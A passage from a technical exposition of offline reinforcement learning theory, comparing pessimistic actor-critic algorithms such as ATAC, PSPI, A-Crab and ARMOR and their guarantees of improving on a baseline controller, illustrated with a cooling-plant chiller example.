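The minimum is taken over whole critics, not state by state. Suppose the plant starts in one of two states with equal probability, and two critics fit the log. One values the states at 10 and 2, the other at 2 and 10, so both predict an expected return of 6. Taking the lowest value in each state would give 2, which neither critic predicts. Many earlier methods subtracted a penalty at each state-action pair, which makes this excess pessimism hard to avoid.

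The threshold ε has to be large enough for the true Q-function of every policy to pass. If F contains all these Q-functions, it is enough to set

ε = 139 V_max² ln(|F||Π| / δ) / n.

With V_max = 20, |F||Π| = 10⁶ and δ = 0.05, a million transitions give ε = 0.93, so critics with a root-mean-square Bellman error of about 1 still pass. The cooling plant would need 29 years to record a million transitions at one decision every fifteen minutes.

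The guarantee compares π̂ with any other policy π in the class, in four steps.

1. The true Q-functions pass the test, so each policy's rating is at most its true return.
2. The algorithm chose π̂, so the rating of π̂ is at least that of π. The true return of π̂ is therefore at least the lowest prediction for π.
3. The true return of π is at most the highest prediction for π among the remaining critics. The shortfall J(π) − J(π̂) is therefore at most the gap between the highest and lowest predictions for π.
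4. Both of these predictions come from critics with small Bellman errors on the log. If the log covers π well, both must be close to J(π), so the gap is small.

The resulting bound is a constant times

V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C ln(|F||Π| / δ) / n ),

where C measures how well the log covers π. The behaviour policy has C = 1, so safe policy improvement follows, with this bound as ζ. In the example above, with γ = 0.95, ζ is 1.6 times the constant, whose value Xie and colleagues do not give.

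Only the fourth step needs Bellman completeness. Without it, the bound gains a term of order b / (1 − γ), where b is the inherent Bellman error, measured on the logged data. If b = 0.1, this term is about 2.

### Why a valid lower bound may not protect the baseline

The first two steps hold without completeness, so every rating is still a valid lower bound on the policy's return, but this does not make the algorithm safe. Suppose the remaining critics in the chiller example predict the following returns.

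| Policy | True return | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's controller | 13.92 | 6 | 16 |
| Always one chiller | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Both intervals contain the true return, but absolute pessimism picks the single chiller, because its rating of 8 is higher than the other policy's 6, and loses 3.92. Absolute pessimism protects the baseline only if the baseline's rating is close to its true return, which completeness and a well-chosen ε ensure. If ε is too small, the test may reject the true Q-function, and the ratings are then no longer lower bounds. If ε is too large, the intervals widen, as they do in the table. When F only approximates the Q-functions, the right ε also depends on how good the approximation is, which the user rarely knows.

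Rating every policy is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also give an iterative version called PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration). Each round, it finds the critic that minimises the current policy's predicted return plus a weight times the corrected score. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η f(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The output is a mixture that picks one round's policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

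More rounds bring the policy closer to the best one for these critics. They also enlarge the set of policies that PSPI could produce, which weakens the statistical bound. With the best number of rounds, the error shrinks as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. For linear classes, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3).

### Relative pessimism

ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, scores a policy by its gain over the behaviour policy. It uses two quantities:

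L(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

E(π, f) = E_μ[ ( f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) )² ].

L(π, f) is the advantage that critic f predicts for the new policy's actions over the recorded ones, and E(π, f) is the Bellman error on the log. For each policy π, the critic f^π is the function in F that minimises L(π, f) + β E(π, f), where β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the Bellman error. ATAC returns the policy that maximises L(π, f^π). A small β allows critics that fit the data badly as long as they make the new policy look worse than the old one.

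Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The policy is the first move and the critic is the response.

Cheng and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the exact solution is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. They assume that F contains Q^π for every policy π in Π, and that Π contains π_b. The proof applies the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped, so that the average runs over the behaviour policy's states, where the log has data, and the Q-function belongs to the new policy:

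(1 − γ)( J(π) − J(π_b) ) = E_μ[ Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) ].

The rest takes six lines.

1. The right-hand side is L(π, Q^π) by definition.
2. It also equals L(π, Q^π) + β E(π, Q^π), because the true Q-function has no Bellman error.
3. This is at least L(π, f^π) + β E(π, f^π), because f^π minimises the sum over a class that contains Q^π.
4. That is at least L(π, f^π), because β and the squared error are never negative. The score of every policy is therefore at most its true gain, scaled by 1 − γ.
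5. The behaviour policy scores exactly 0. For every critic, the average of f over the policy's actions equals its average over the recorded actions, since the same policy produced them.
6. ATAC picks the policy with the highest score, which is at least 0, so its true gain is also at least 0.

Absolute pessimism lacks the fifth line. In the chiller table, the single chiller's relative score is at most its true gain, which is negative, while the engineer's controller scores 0 whatever the critics predict.

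Cheng and colleagues use the term "robust policy improvement" for a guarantee that holds over a known range of settings. Such a guarantee also suggests tuning the algorithm by starting at β = 0 and raising β until measured performance drops. This requires running each new policy on the real plant, but none should be much worse than the current one.

### Why the proof does not need completeness

A real algorithm cannot calculate E(π, f) exactly, so it must estimate the Bellman error with the corrected score, which is too low for some critics if F is incomplete. The proof still works because it only requires the error term to be zero for the true Q-function and never negative. With unlimited data, the corrected score meets both conditions. Q^π is its own Bellman backup, so it is the best fit in F and scores zero. No critic can score below zero because each critic is itself a candidate for the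 best fit.

An incomplete class therefore lets too many critics pass as consistent, but it never excludes the true one. The extra critics can lower the minimum predicted advantage but not raise it. A good policy's score may then drop below 0, and ATAC may miss a real improvement, but the extra critics cannot make it accept a policy worse than the baseline.

The same result appears in the decomposition that Cheng and colleagues use for finite logs. When they compare ATAC's policy with any policy π, the bound contains the average Bellman error f − T^{π̂} f over the log minus its average over the states that π visits. If π is the behaviour policy, these averages are equal, however large the Bellman error is. For any other policy, controlling the difference requires both coverage and completeness.

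### Finite logs and the price of a large β

Write D = ln(|F||Π| / δ), and let π̄ be the mixture of policies that ATAC returns. Proposition 6 of Cheng and colleagues says that, with high probability, J(π_b) − J(π̄) is at most a constant times

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(D / n) + β V_max² D / ( (1 − γ) n ),

plus an optimisation error. It needs realizability for every policy in Π and a behaviour policy in Π, but not completeness.

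The first term accounts for the error in estimating average advantages from n transitions. The second arises because the corrected score of the true Q-function is not exactly zero on a finite log. Another function in F may fit the noise better by about V_max² D / n, and β multiplies this difference.

Theorem 5 compares π̄ with any policy that the log covers well, and it does need completeness. Its shortfall is of order

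V_max √C / (1 − γ) × (D / n)^(1/3),

plus the optimisation error. The exponent comes from a compromise over β. The critic can lower the predicted advantage by at most about V_max, so it accepts a mean squared Bellman error of up to about V_max / β. The root of this, √(V_max / β), shrinks as β grows, while the noise term from Proposition 6 grows in proportion to β. They balance when β is of order (n / D)^(2/3) / V_max. (The short version of the theorem gives a different power of V_max, but only the one in the appendix leads to the stated bound.)

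With a million transitions and the same numbers as before, the balancing weight is about 76. The table gives the safety bound at several weights, without the constant and the optimisation error.

| Weight β | Estimation term | Noise term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 76 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |

Returns lie between 0 and 20, so the weight that suits Theorem 5 almost removes the safety guarantee at this log size. With longer logs, the guarantee holds at any fixed β or any β that grows more slowly than n. But the fastest rate for safety requires β to be at most of order √n, and the near-optimality bound then shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

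The main bounds compare as follows.

| Algorithm | Compared with | Completeness? | Error shrinks as | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pessimism, full search | Any well-covered policy | Yes | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| PSPI | Any well-covered policy | Yes | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| ATAC, Theorem 5 | Any well-covered policy | Yes | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| ATAC, Proposition 6, with β up to order √n | Behaviour policy | No | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

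The rates for PSPI and ATAC are closer than the table suggests, because PSPI's is for an unrestricted policy class, and Cheng and colleagues say ATAC would have the same rate with that class. They could also reach n^(−1/2) by replacing the penalty with a strict limit on the Bellman error, but this is harder to implement. Golowich and Moitra mention a later analysis that reaches n^(−1/2) for ATAC with a restricted policy class. However, *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows with a counterexample that ATAC cannot always reach this rate.

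### Two actions without a Bellman error term

At β = 0, the objectives do not depend on rewards or transitions. Cheng and colleagues remark that absolute pessimism then gives "degenerate solutions", while ATAC imitates the behaviour policy. A one-step version of the chiller problem shows both effects.

The episode ends after one decision. Running two chillers earns an average reward of 0.7, and running one earns 0.5. The behaviour policy runs two chillers with probability 0.8, so its average reward is 0.66. The critic can be any function with values between 0 and 1, so realizability and completeness both hold, and the log is long enough to determine every average exactly.

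Let p be the new policy's probability of running two chillers. The absolute objective looks for the critic with the lowest predicted reward, p f(two) + (1 − p) f(one). The lowest value is 0, from the critic that is zero for both actions, whatever p is. The relative objective looks for the lowest value of

(p − 0.8) × ( f(two) − f(one) ).

If p is above 0.8, the minimising critic gives two chillers the value 0 and one chiller the value 1. If p is below 0.8, it swaps these values. The score is −|p − 0.8| in both cases.

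| Probability of two chillers | True average reward | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.8 |

Every policy ties under the absolute objective, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties and may well be the single chiller. The behaviour policy is the only maximiser under the relative objective. ATAC therefore misses the available gain of 0.04, which it cannot detect without using rewards.

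Absolute pessimism can also fail at a small positive weight. PSPI starts from the uniform policy, which has a true average reward of 0.60. At a weight of 0.2, lowering the critic's prediction of this reward to zero adds a penalty of only 0.09, so the critic is again zero for both actions. The update then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the policy never changes. The next table shows where PSPI and ATAC settle if both use PSPI's policy update.

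| Weight | PSPI: probability of two chillers | PSPI: reward | ATAC: probability of two chillers | ATAC: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 3.125 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

At well-chosen weights, the algorithms return similar policies, though solving ATAC's two-player problem exactly gives a slightly more cautious one, with a probability of 0.83 at a weight of 1. At low weights, PSPI returns a policy worse than the behaviour policy, even with a perfect log and a class that contains every function.

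### Critics that cannot tell actions apart

Relative pessimism can also degenerate. Suppose every critic in F depends only on the state, so that f(s, two) = f(s, one). Then f(s, π) equals f(s, a) for every policy and every recorded action, and L(π, f) is always 0. All policies tie for every β and any amount of data.

This does not contradict Proposition 3. If F contained the true Q-functions, the actions would have equal values and all policies would be equally good. In the chiller problem, running two chillers is better by 0.2, so the class fails realizability and the proposition doesn't apply. The result is worse if every critic in F gives the single chiller a higher value. L is then largest at p = 0, so ATAC always runs one chiller, and the loss of 0.16 is certain instead of depending on a tie.

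An algorithm that chooses the critic before the policy can produce critics of this kind even when the function class contains every function. Cheng and colleagues show this for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used algorithm that also lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log. Without its Bellman error term, CQL chooses the critic that minimises the largest advantage any policy could have over the behaviour policy.

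In the chiller problem, let g = f(two) − f(one). If g is positive, the best reply is to always run two chillers, which gives an advantage of 0.2g. If g is negative, the best reply is to always run one, which gives an advantage of 0.8|g|. This advantage is smallest at g = 0, where the critic gives both actions the same value and so does not determine which policy to use. ATAC chooses the policy first and then the worst critic for that policy, so it returns the behaviour policy.

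The argument assumes that the critic class includes constant functions and that the policy class includes the greedy policy for each critic. CQL normally keeps its Bellman error term, so removing it is an extreme setting, but ATAC is safe in the same setting.

### Why realizability for every policy is demanding

In a one-step problem, all policies have the same Q-function, which is the average reward of each action. With more steps, the Q-function also depends on where each action leads and what the policy does afterwards. Suppose an action in the cooling plant leads to one of ten states, and the controller has two options in each. A deterministic policy can act in these states in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. For each way, the value of the first action is its reward plus a different average of later values, weighted by the transition probabilities. F has to contain all the resulting Q-functions.

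Complicated transitions therefore lead to complicated Q-functions, even if the reward is simple. Whether the rooms stay within their limits may depend on one thermometer, but the chance of reaching a given state an hour later may depend on a hundred readings. The critic has to capture that dependence for every policy in Π.

A few features are enough to represent every policy's Q-function if the transitions have a suitable structure. In a linear MDP, which Jiang and Xie use as a standard example, each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with weights that depend on the next state. Rewards are linear in the same features. Every policy's Q-function and every Bellman backup are then linear in them too, so the linear class is complete, and the completeness assumption that Proposition 6 avoids already holds. In Foster and colleagues' environment, by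 contrast, two functions are enough to satisfy realizability for every policy, but a complete class would have to be enormous. That environment depends on rewards that exactly cancel the differences between states, which seems unlikely in a real plant.

Shrinking Π reduces the number of Q-functions that F has to contain, but Π must still include the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy runs one chiller 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.54, and Π contains only the two deterministic policies. At β = 0, ATAC always runs one chiller, the more common action, and its reward is only 0.50. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a behaviour policy outside Π explains why ATAC did worse than the demonstrators on logs of human demonstrations.

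### Baselines that did not produce the log

ATAC compares the new policy's actions with the recorded ones, so its baseline is always the behaviour policy. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction by using models instead of critics. Their algorithm, ARMOR, keeps the models in its class that fit the log almost as well as the best one. It then maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline across these models, as Petrik and colleagues did for small environments. By the same argument, if the true environment is among these models and Π contains the baseline, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, even if the log does not cover the baseline.

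Their example is a row of five cells, with the start in the middle, a reward of 0.1 at the left end and a reward of 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the baseline always moves right. An algorithm that ignores the baseline would learn to move left. But in some models that fit the log, the baseline reaches a large reward on the right, and a policy that moves left does much worse. The only policy with a worst-case gain of at least 0 copies the baseline where there are no data.

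ARMOR's tolerance α limits how much worse than the best model another model may fit the data. Any α above a known threshold is safe, and a larger one only makes the algorithm more cautious. However, ARMOR requires the model class to contain the true model. This is a stronger realizability assumption than the one in Proposition 6, because the true model determines the Q-function of every policy.

### From the proof's optimiser to gradient training

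All these guarantees assume that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly or nearly exactly. The critic's problem has one minimisation inside another, because computing the corrected score requires finding a best fit. Linear classes allow an exact solution, but Jiang and Xie note that tractability is less clear for neural networks.

ATAC's theory assumes a "no-regret" method for updating the policy. For any sequence of critics, such a method produces policies whose average predicted value approaches that of the best fixed policy, in the states that fixed policy visits. PSPI's update achieves this by treating each state separately. With four actions, V_max = 20 and γ = 0.95, the bound on its optimisation error falls to 1 after about 111,000 rounds, each of which fits a new critic.

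In practice, the policy is usually a neural network, and one set of weights determines its actions in every state, so a change that helps in one state may do harm in another. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) call this "contextual coupling" in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*. They construct two small problems and show that every update rule in a broad class, including standard gradient steps on the log, has constant average regret on at least one of them, even with unlimited data, good coverage and exact critics.

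The regret can be negative in some states, so its average can be zero on the log but positive for the policy we want to match. Suppose the log contains two states equally often, and that policy spends 90% of its time in the first. A regret of 1 in the first state and −1 in the second averages to 0 on the log but to 0.8 for the policy. Coverage doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much an average can grow only when the quantity is never negative.

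This objection is stronger against Theorem 5 than against Proposition 6. When the policy to match is the behaviour policy, the log already contains its states in the right proportions, so an optimiser can measure the relevant regret directly. But training can still produce a policy worse than the baseline. In a small experiment by Li and colleagues, the log came from the policy to match, and an update that fitted the critic's advantages by least squares levelled off at a worse policy. The policy network could not represent the changes implied by those advantages. A second update, which matched only the average advantage, came close to the policy to match. In this setting, the second update amounts to imitating the recorded actions.

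The neural-network version of ATAC departs from its theory in three ways:

- It trains the policy with Adam, a standard gradient method that has no proven regret bound for neural networks. The policy's step size is a thousand times smaller than the critic's, so that the critic stays close to its minimum for the current policy.
- It returns a single policy from late in training, whereas the theorems cover the mixture of all rounds.
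- It replaces the corrected score with an equal mix of two squared temporal-difference errors. One uses the critic's own value for the next state, and the other uses the lower value from two slowly updated copies. With the second error alone, training became unstable, and with the first alone, the policies were poor.

The third change affects the proof. With random transitions, the true Q-function has a nonzero uncorrected error, and a wrong critic can have a smaller error, as in the example of restarting a stalled chiller. If the penalty were this error alone, a policy's score could exceed its true scaled gain by up to β times the difference between the two errors. In the restart example, the difference was at least 0.023, so at β = 10 a policy could score above the baseline while its scaled return was 0.23 lower. With deterministic transitions and rewards, the true Q-function has zero error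 and the proof holds for this penalty.

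## Guarantees that do without Bellman completeness

ATAC's guarantee against the behaviour policy does not need Bellman completeness, but its guarantee against any other policy does. Without the second guarantee, an algorithm may be safe and still never improve on the baseline. Researchers have replaced completeness in two main ways. One adds a class of functions that model how often a policy visits each state and action relative to the logged data. The other uses models of the environment instead of critics. Both require knowledge that the user may not have.

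### Averaging the Bellman error instead of squaring it

An algorithm that uses the squared Bellman error has to correct it for random rewards and transitions, and this correction is reliable only if F is complete. An average of the unsquared errors needs no correction, because positive and negative errors can cancel. In the stalled chiller example, the true critic's recorded error at the restart is −0.475 when the restart works and +0.475 when it fails. Each happens half the time, so the average is zero.

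For predicting a policy's return, the average is all that matters. For any critic f, the predicted return of π minus the true one is exactly

1/(1 − γ) × E_π[ f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) ].

The wrong critic in the restart example gives a working chiller the value 0.84 instead of 1, and a failed one 0.16 instead of 0. A policy that restarts the chiller reaches both states equally often, so these errors cancel, and the critic correctly predicts a return of 0.475. The errors would not cancel for a policy that reached the working state more often.

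The log only gives averages over its own states and actions. To get the average for π, an algorithm has to multiply each recorded error by the ratio that defines coverage,

w^π(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Nobody knows this ratio in advance, so the algorithm needs a second function class, W, of candidate ratios. The algorithm penalises a critic by its largest average error under any ratio in W.

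### A-Crab

The algorithm in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* is called A-Crab, for "Actor-Critic Regularized by Average Bellman error". It keeps ATAC's relative objective L(π, f), the advantage that critic f predicts for the new policy over the recorded actions, and replaces the squared error with

E(π, f) = max over w in W of | E_μ[ w(s, a) × ( f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) ) ] |.

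The critic f^π again minimises L(π, f) + β E(π, f), and the policy again maximises L(π, f^π). The theory makes three main assumptions:

- F contains the Q-function of every policy in Π, as for ATAC.
- W contains the ratio w^π of the policy π that A-Crab has to compete with. It also contains the constant 1, which is the behaviour policy's ratio.
- For every w in W, the root-mean-square value √E_μ[w²] is at most a constant C₂.

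The proof splits the shortfall of A-Crab's policy π̂ against π into four terms. Scaled by 1 − γ, it equals

E_μ[ f − T^π̂ f ] + E_π[ T^π̂ f − f ] + E_π[ f(s, π) − f(s, π̂) ] + L(π̂, f) − L(π̂, Q^π̂),

counting the last difference as one term. The first two terms are average Bellman errors under ratios that W contains, so together they are at most 2E(π̂, f). With β = 2, the critic minimises L + 2E, and the true Q-function has E = 0, so L(π̂, f) + 2E(π̂, f) is at most L(π̂, Q^π̂). The first, second and fourth terms therefore add up to at most zero. Only the third remains, and it is the optimiser's regret.

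With a finite log of n transitions, the shortfall is at most a constant times

V_max C₂ / (1 − γ) × √( ln(|F||Π||W| / δ) / n ),

plus a term of order 1/n and the optimisation error. To reduce the error tenfold, A-Crab needs 100 times as much data, whereas ATAC's rate of n^(−1/3) requires 1,000 times as much. Take the earlier numbers, with a million transitions, V_max = 20 and γ = 0.95, and add a thousand candidate ratios with C₂ = 2. Leaving out the unknown constants, A-Crab's bound is 3.9. ATAC's is 20.5 for a coverage ratio of 4, which is more than the largest possible return.

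The robust policy improvement theorem covers every β ≥ 0. It bounds the loss against the behaviour policy by at most about (β + 1) times the bound above. The first two terms of the decomposition cancel in this case because both averages are taken over the log's distribution. If β grows with the log's size, the bound goes to zero as long as β grows more slowly than √n. ATAC's safety bound allows faster growth, at any rate slower than n. But A-Crab needs a large β less, since β = 2 works for both theorems at every log size.

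### A problem on which ATAC is slower

Proposition 4.1 of the A-Crab paper uses a one-step problem that satisfies both realizability and completeness to show that no part of the difference in rates comes from a loose proof for ATAC.

The first action always earns 0.51, and the second earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The log contains a million decisions (n), of which 10,000 are the second action. There are two critics. Both value the first action at 0.51, but the correct critic values the second at 0.50 and the wrong one values it at 0.52. The policy must always take the first action or always take the second. ATAC's weight β is n^(2/3), or 10,000, which is the best order for its near-optimality bound.

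When the second action's recorded average exceeds about 0.515, the wrong critic fits the log better, and β multiplies this advantage enough to outweigh pessimism. ATAC then evaluates the second action with the wrong critic and switches to it, doing 0.01 worse than the first action and 0.0099 worse than the behaviour policy. The construction makes the actions more alike as the log grows, so the loss shrinks, but only as n^(−1/3).

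This happens on about one log in 700, so the example settles the question about rates but does not show that ATAC fails often. Even with ζ = 0, the failure rate is within the limit for a user who accepts δ = 0.05.

A-Crab avoids the mistake only if W is small enough. If W contains just the constant 1 and the ratio for always taking the first action, A-Crab with β = 2 takes the first action on every such log. Adding the ratio for the second action, which is 100 on that action and 0 on the other, makes A-Crab fail on the same logs as ATAC. It also raises C₂ from about 1 to 10, so this loss is within the theorem's bound. The user has to include the ratio of a good policy in W but leave out ratios that put large weights on rare actions.

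### Two ways to measure coverage

A-Crab's bound depends on a typical ratio of the policy's visits to the data's, whereas the usual coverage measure takes the largest ratio, which can be much higher. Suppose one chiller runs in 1 of every 10,000 logged decisions, but in 1 of every 100 under the policy to compete with. The ratio for that decision is 100.

| | Two chillers | One chiller |
|---|---|---|
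| Share of the log | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Share under the policy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 0.99 | 100 |

The policy takes the rare action 1% of the time and the log contains it 0.01% of the time, so the largest ratio is 100. The mean square of the ratio over the log is 0.9999 × 0.99² + 0.0001 × 100², or about 1.98, and its root is 1.41. The mean square is this small because it equals the average ratio over the policy's own visits, where the rare action counts for only 1%. The usual bounds require data in proportion to the largest ratio, while A-Crab's requires data in proportion to the mean square, which is about 50 times smaller. If the action becomes rarer in the log and the policy's probability of taking it remains the square root of the log's, the largest ratio grows without limit, but the root mean square never exceeds √2.

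This change doesn't help a policy that always runs one chiller, because all its visits have the same large ratio. ATAC's theory instead compares the squared Bellman errors of the critics in F under the policy with those under the log. This measure can be small if F is limited, but it approaches the largest ratio as F grows.

### A-Crab with neural networks

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares A-Crab with ATAC on four kinds of log from each of three simulated robots, using eight random seeds. It reports higher returns and smaller spread for A-Crab in several of these settings, including random logs from a walking robot.

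The tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorems. It takes W to be all functions with values between 0 and a limit C∞, because the penalty under the worst weights is then simply C∞ times the average positive error or the average negative error, whichever is larger in magnitude. But such weights can fit the noise in individual transitions, so in the restart example the true critic would have a penalty of 0.079 C∞ instead of zero. The tested version also keeps ATAC's squared error as a second penalty, because the combination worked better in practice.

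The experiments used ATAC's β for each log but chose C∞ from eight values by grid search, so A-Crab had an extra setting to tune. The results suggest that adding the average error can help, but the experiments didn't test the guarantee or the faster rate.

### Assumptions about a single policy

A-Crab still needs the Q-function of every policy in Π. Two papers from 2022 reduce this to one value function and one ratio, but they make other assumptions. Their goal is a near-optimal policy rather than an improvement on a baseline.

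Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, search for the best distribution of visits directly. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, maximises

E_μ[ w(s, a) r(s, a) ] − α E_μ[ h(w(s, a)) ],

where h is a convex function such as the square. The weights must describe visits that a real policy could make, so the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. A multiplier for each state enforces this condition, and these multipliers play the part of a value function. The classes need to contain only the best w and the matching value function, and the log needs to cover only the corresponding policy.

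Without the penalty α, weights that no real policy has can solve the objective. In one counterexample, two actions at the start have the same optimal value. One leads to a state where the log shows how to collect a reward of 1. The other can lead to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the log has no decisions from that state. Both states have the same optimal value, so the multipliers can't distinguish them, and the algorithm may enter the unknown state and choose the wrong action there even with unlimited data. With α above zero, the objective has a unique solution, and weights that score close to the best must also be close to the best weights.

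The penalty slows learning. The error relative to the regularised optimum shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Halving the error relative to the true optimum takes 64 times as much, because α has to shrink along with the error.

A baseline guarantee needs only the faster of these rates. If the logged data weights time steps the same way the return does, the behaviour policy corresponds to w = 1 everywhere. The average of w is always 1 and h is convex, so no other weights have a smaller penalty. The regularised optimum therefore has at least the behaviour policy's return for any α, and PRO-RL can fall below that return by at most its learning error. PRO-RL needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, or an estimate of them, to turn the weights into a policy.

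Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, avoid the penalty by assuming that in every state the best action is better than the second best by at least a known gap. Their algorithm considers only critics that have this gap and whose average Bellman errors are small under every w in W. It picks the one that predicts the lowest return from the start, then takes the action that this critic ranks highest.

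Without the gap assumption, the method can estimate the optimal return but may not find a policy that achieves it. In the paper's example, going left from the start leads to a reward of 1, and going right leads to a reward of 0. The log contains only the path to the left. A critic that assigns both directions a value of 1 has no error on this log and predicts the correct optimal return. If the algorithm breaks the tie by going right, its policy earns 0. The gap assumption excludes this critic because it gives both directions the same value.

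More generally, wherever the learned policy would depart from the optimal one along the optimal path, the critic must value the chosen action higher by at least the gap. Since the algorithm picked the critic with the lowest prediction, its prediction cannot exceed the true optimum, and this limits how often such departures can occur. For H steps, the theorem requires

8 C² H⁷ ln( 2|F||W|H / δ ) / (ε² gap²)

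transitions in total, where C is the largest ratio and ε the permitted shortfall. With H = 20, C = 2, a gap of 0.1, ε = 1, a million combinations of critic and weight, and δ = 0.05, this is about 84 trillion.

| Algorithm | Classes must contain | The log must cover | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Crab | Every policy's Q-function and one policy's ratio | The policy to compete with | 4 times |
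| PRO-RL | The regularised optimum's value function and ratio | The regularised optimum | 16 times |
| Chen and Jiang | The optimal Q-function, with a gap, and the optimal ratio | The optimal policy | 4 times |

Chen and Jiang's guarantee is less useful for protecting a baseline than its rate suggests. If the log does not cover the optimal policy, the theorem guarantees nothing, even relative to the policy that produced the log. The gap is also unknown in practice, so they propose trying successively smaller guesses at it and running each resulting policy in the real environment, which a batch method is supposed to avoid.

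An earlier method by Xie and Jiang (2021) needs no weights and only requires F to contain the optimal Q-function, but its condition on the data is even stronger than coverage of every policy. According to the A-Crab paper, the behaviour policy must give every action at least some minimum probability in every state. A controller that always makes the same choice in a given state violates this condition.

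None of these results contradicts the proof by Foster and colleagues that good coverage and every policy's Q-function are not enough. In their environment, the difficulty is telling reachable intermediate states from unreachable ones. A policy's ratio is zero on exactly the unreachable states, so W would need a separate function for each possible set of them. Zhan and colleagues point out that such a class would be too large for a useful bound. The weights move the difficulty from F to W, and they help only where a good policy's ratio is simple enough to model.

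### Models and arbitrary baselines

ARMOR, the algorithm of Bhardwaj and colleagues, maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline across all models that fit the log within a tolerance α of the best one. Its safety proof is the same as for robust baseline regret. The baseline's gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least 0. If the true environment is among these models, the policy's true gain is also at least 0. The proof does not depend on where the log came from.

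In the five-cell example, the log covers only the left side and the baseline always moves right. Suppose each end gives its reward (0.1 on the left, 1 on the right) once, on the second step. With γ = 0.95, two of the models that fit the log produce these results.

| Policy | Gain if the right end pays 1 | Gain if it pays 0 | Worst gain | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −0.855 | 0.095 | −0.855 | 0.095 |
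| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute pessimism selects by the last column and goes left, losing 0.855. ARMOR selects by the worst gain and goes right. If the right end paid nothing, ARMOR would still go right and miss the 0.095 known from the log to be available. Its guarantee is relative to the baseline, so it is weak when the baseline is poor.

The choice of baseline also determines whether ARMOR can improve at all. If the baseline is the best policy in any one of the plausible models, every other policy has a gain of at most 0 in that model, so ARMOR finds no improvement. Plain batch learning always returns the best policy of the best-fitting model, so ARMOR cannot improve on a policy that plain batch learning produced from the same log. In the chiller example, if someone had already adopted the single chiller after two lucky trials, ARMOR would keep it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove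 that ARMOR cannot improve on its own output either, so running it again on the same log brings no further gain.

To compete with other policies as well, ARMOR needs coverage of both the baseline and the policy to match. The shortfall is then at most a constant times

( √C_π + √C_{π_b} ) × V_max / (1 − γ) × √( ln(|M| / δ) / n ),

where |M| is the number of models in the class. This requires α to be set at a particular multiple of ln(|M| / δ), while safety holds for that value and anything larger. The threshold does not depend on n, because the fitting error is a sum over transitions and not an average. However, the theorem does not give the multiple, so the user has to choose α by judgement.

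The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm finds the worst model for each policy. If the search stops early, it overstates the policy's worst-case gain, so the true gain may be negative even if the estimate is not. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the neural-network version, which they tested on standard benchmarks.

### Why a true model is a stronger demand than completeness

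Zhan and colleagues note that a class of models containing the true one is enough to build function classes that satisfy a version of completeness. The first class, F, contains the Q-function of every policy in every model. The second, G, contains the backup of each function in F under every policy and model. Since one of the models is true, G contains the true backup of every function in F, and the corrected score works if its best fit comes from G.

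With 1,000 models and a million policies, F has at most 10⁹ functions and G at most 10¹⁸. These classes are large but manageable, because the error bounds depend on the natural logarithm of a class's size, which is about 41 for G.

The reverse construction is impossible in general, because a model has to predict things that a critic can leave out. Suppose the reward in the cooling plant depends on one thermometer, whose next reading depends only on its present reading and the action. If the policies also depend only on this thermometer, the class of all functions of its reading and the action is complete. The critic doesn't need the other readings in the state, but a model of the full state has to predict them all, even if there are a hundred with complicated patterns.

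If the transitions are too complicated for the model class, the class does not contain the true environment and ARMOR's proof fails. Suppose a single fan has a 1% chance of failing per step in cool weather and 20% in hot weather, but every model in the class assumes the same rate in both. If 90% of the recorded steps with one fan were in cool weather, the pooled failure rate is 2.9%. The baseline adds a second fan when it is hot. Removing that fan would increase the reward by 0.1 per step, while a failure reduces it by 1.

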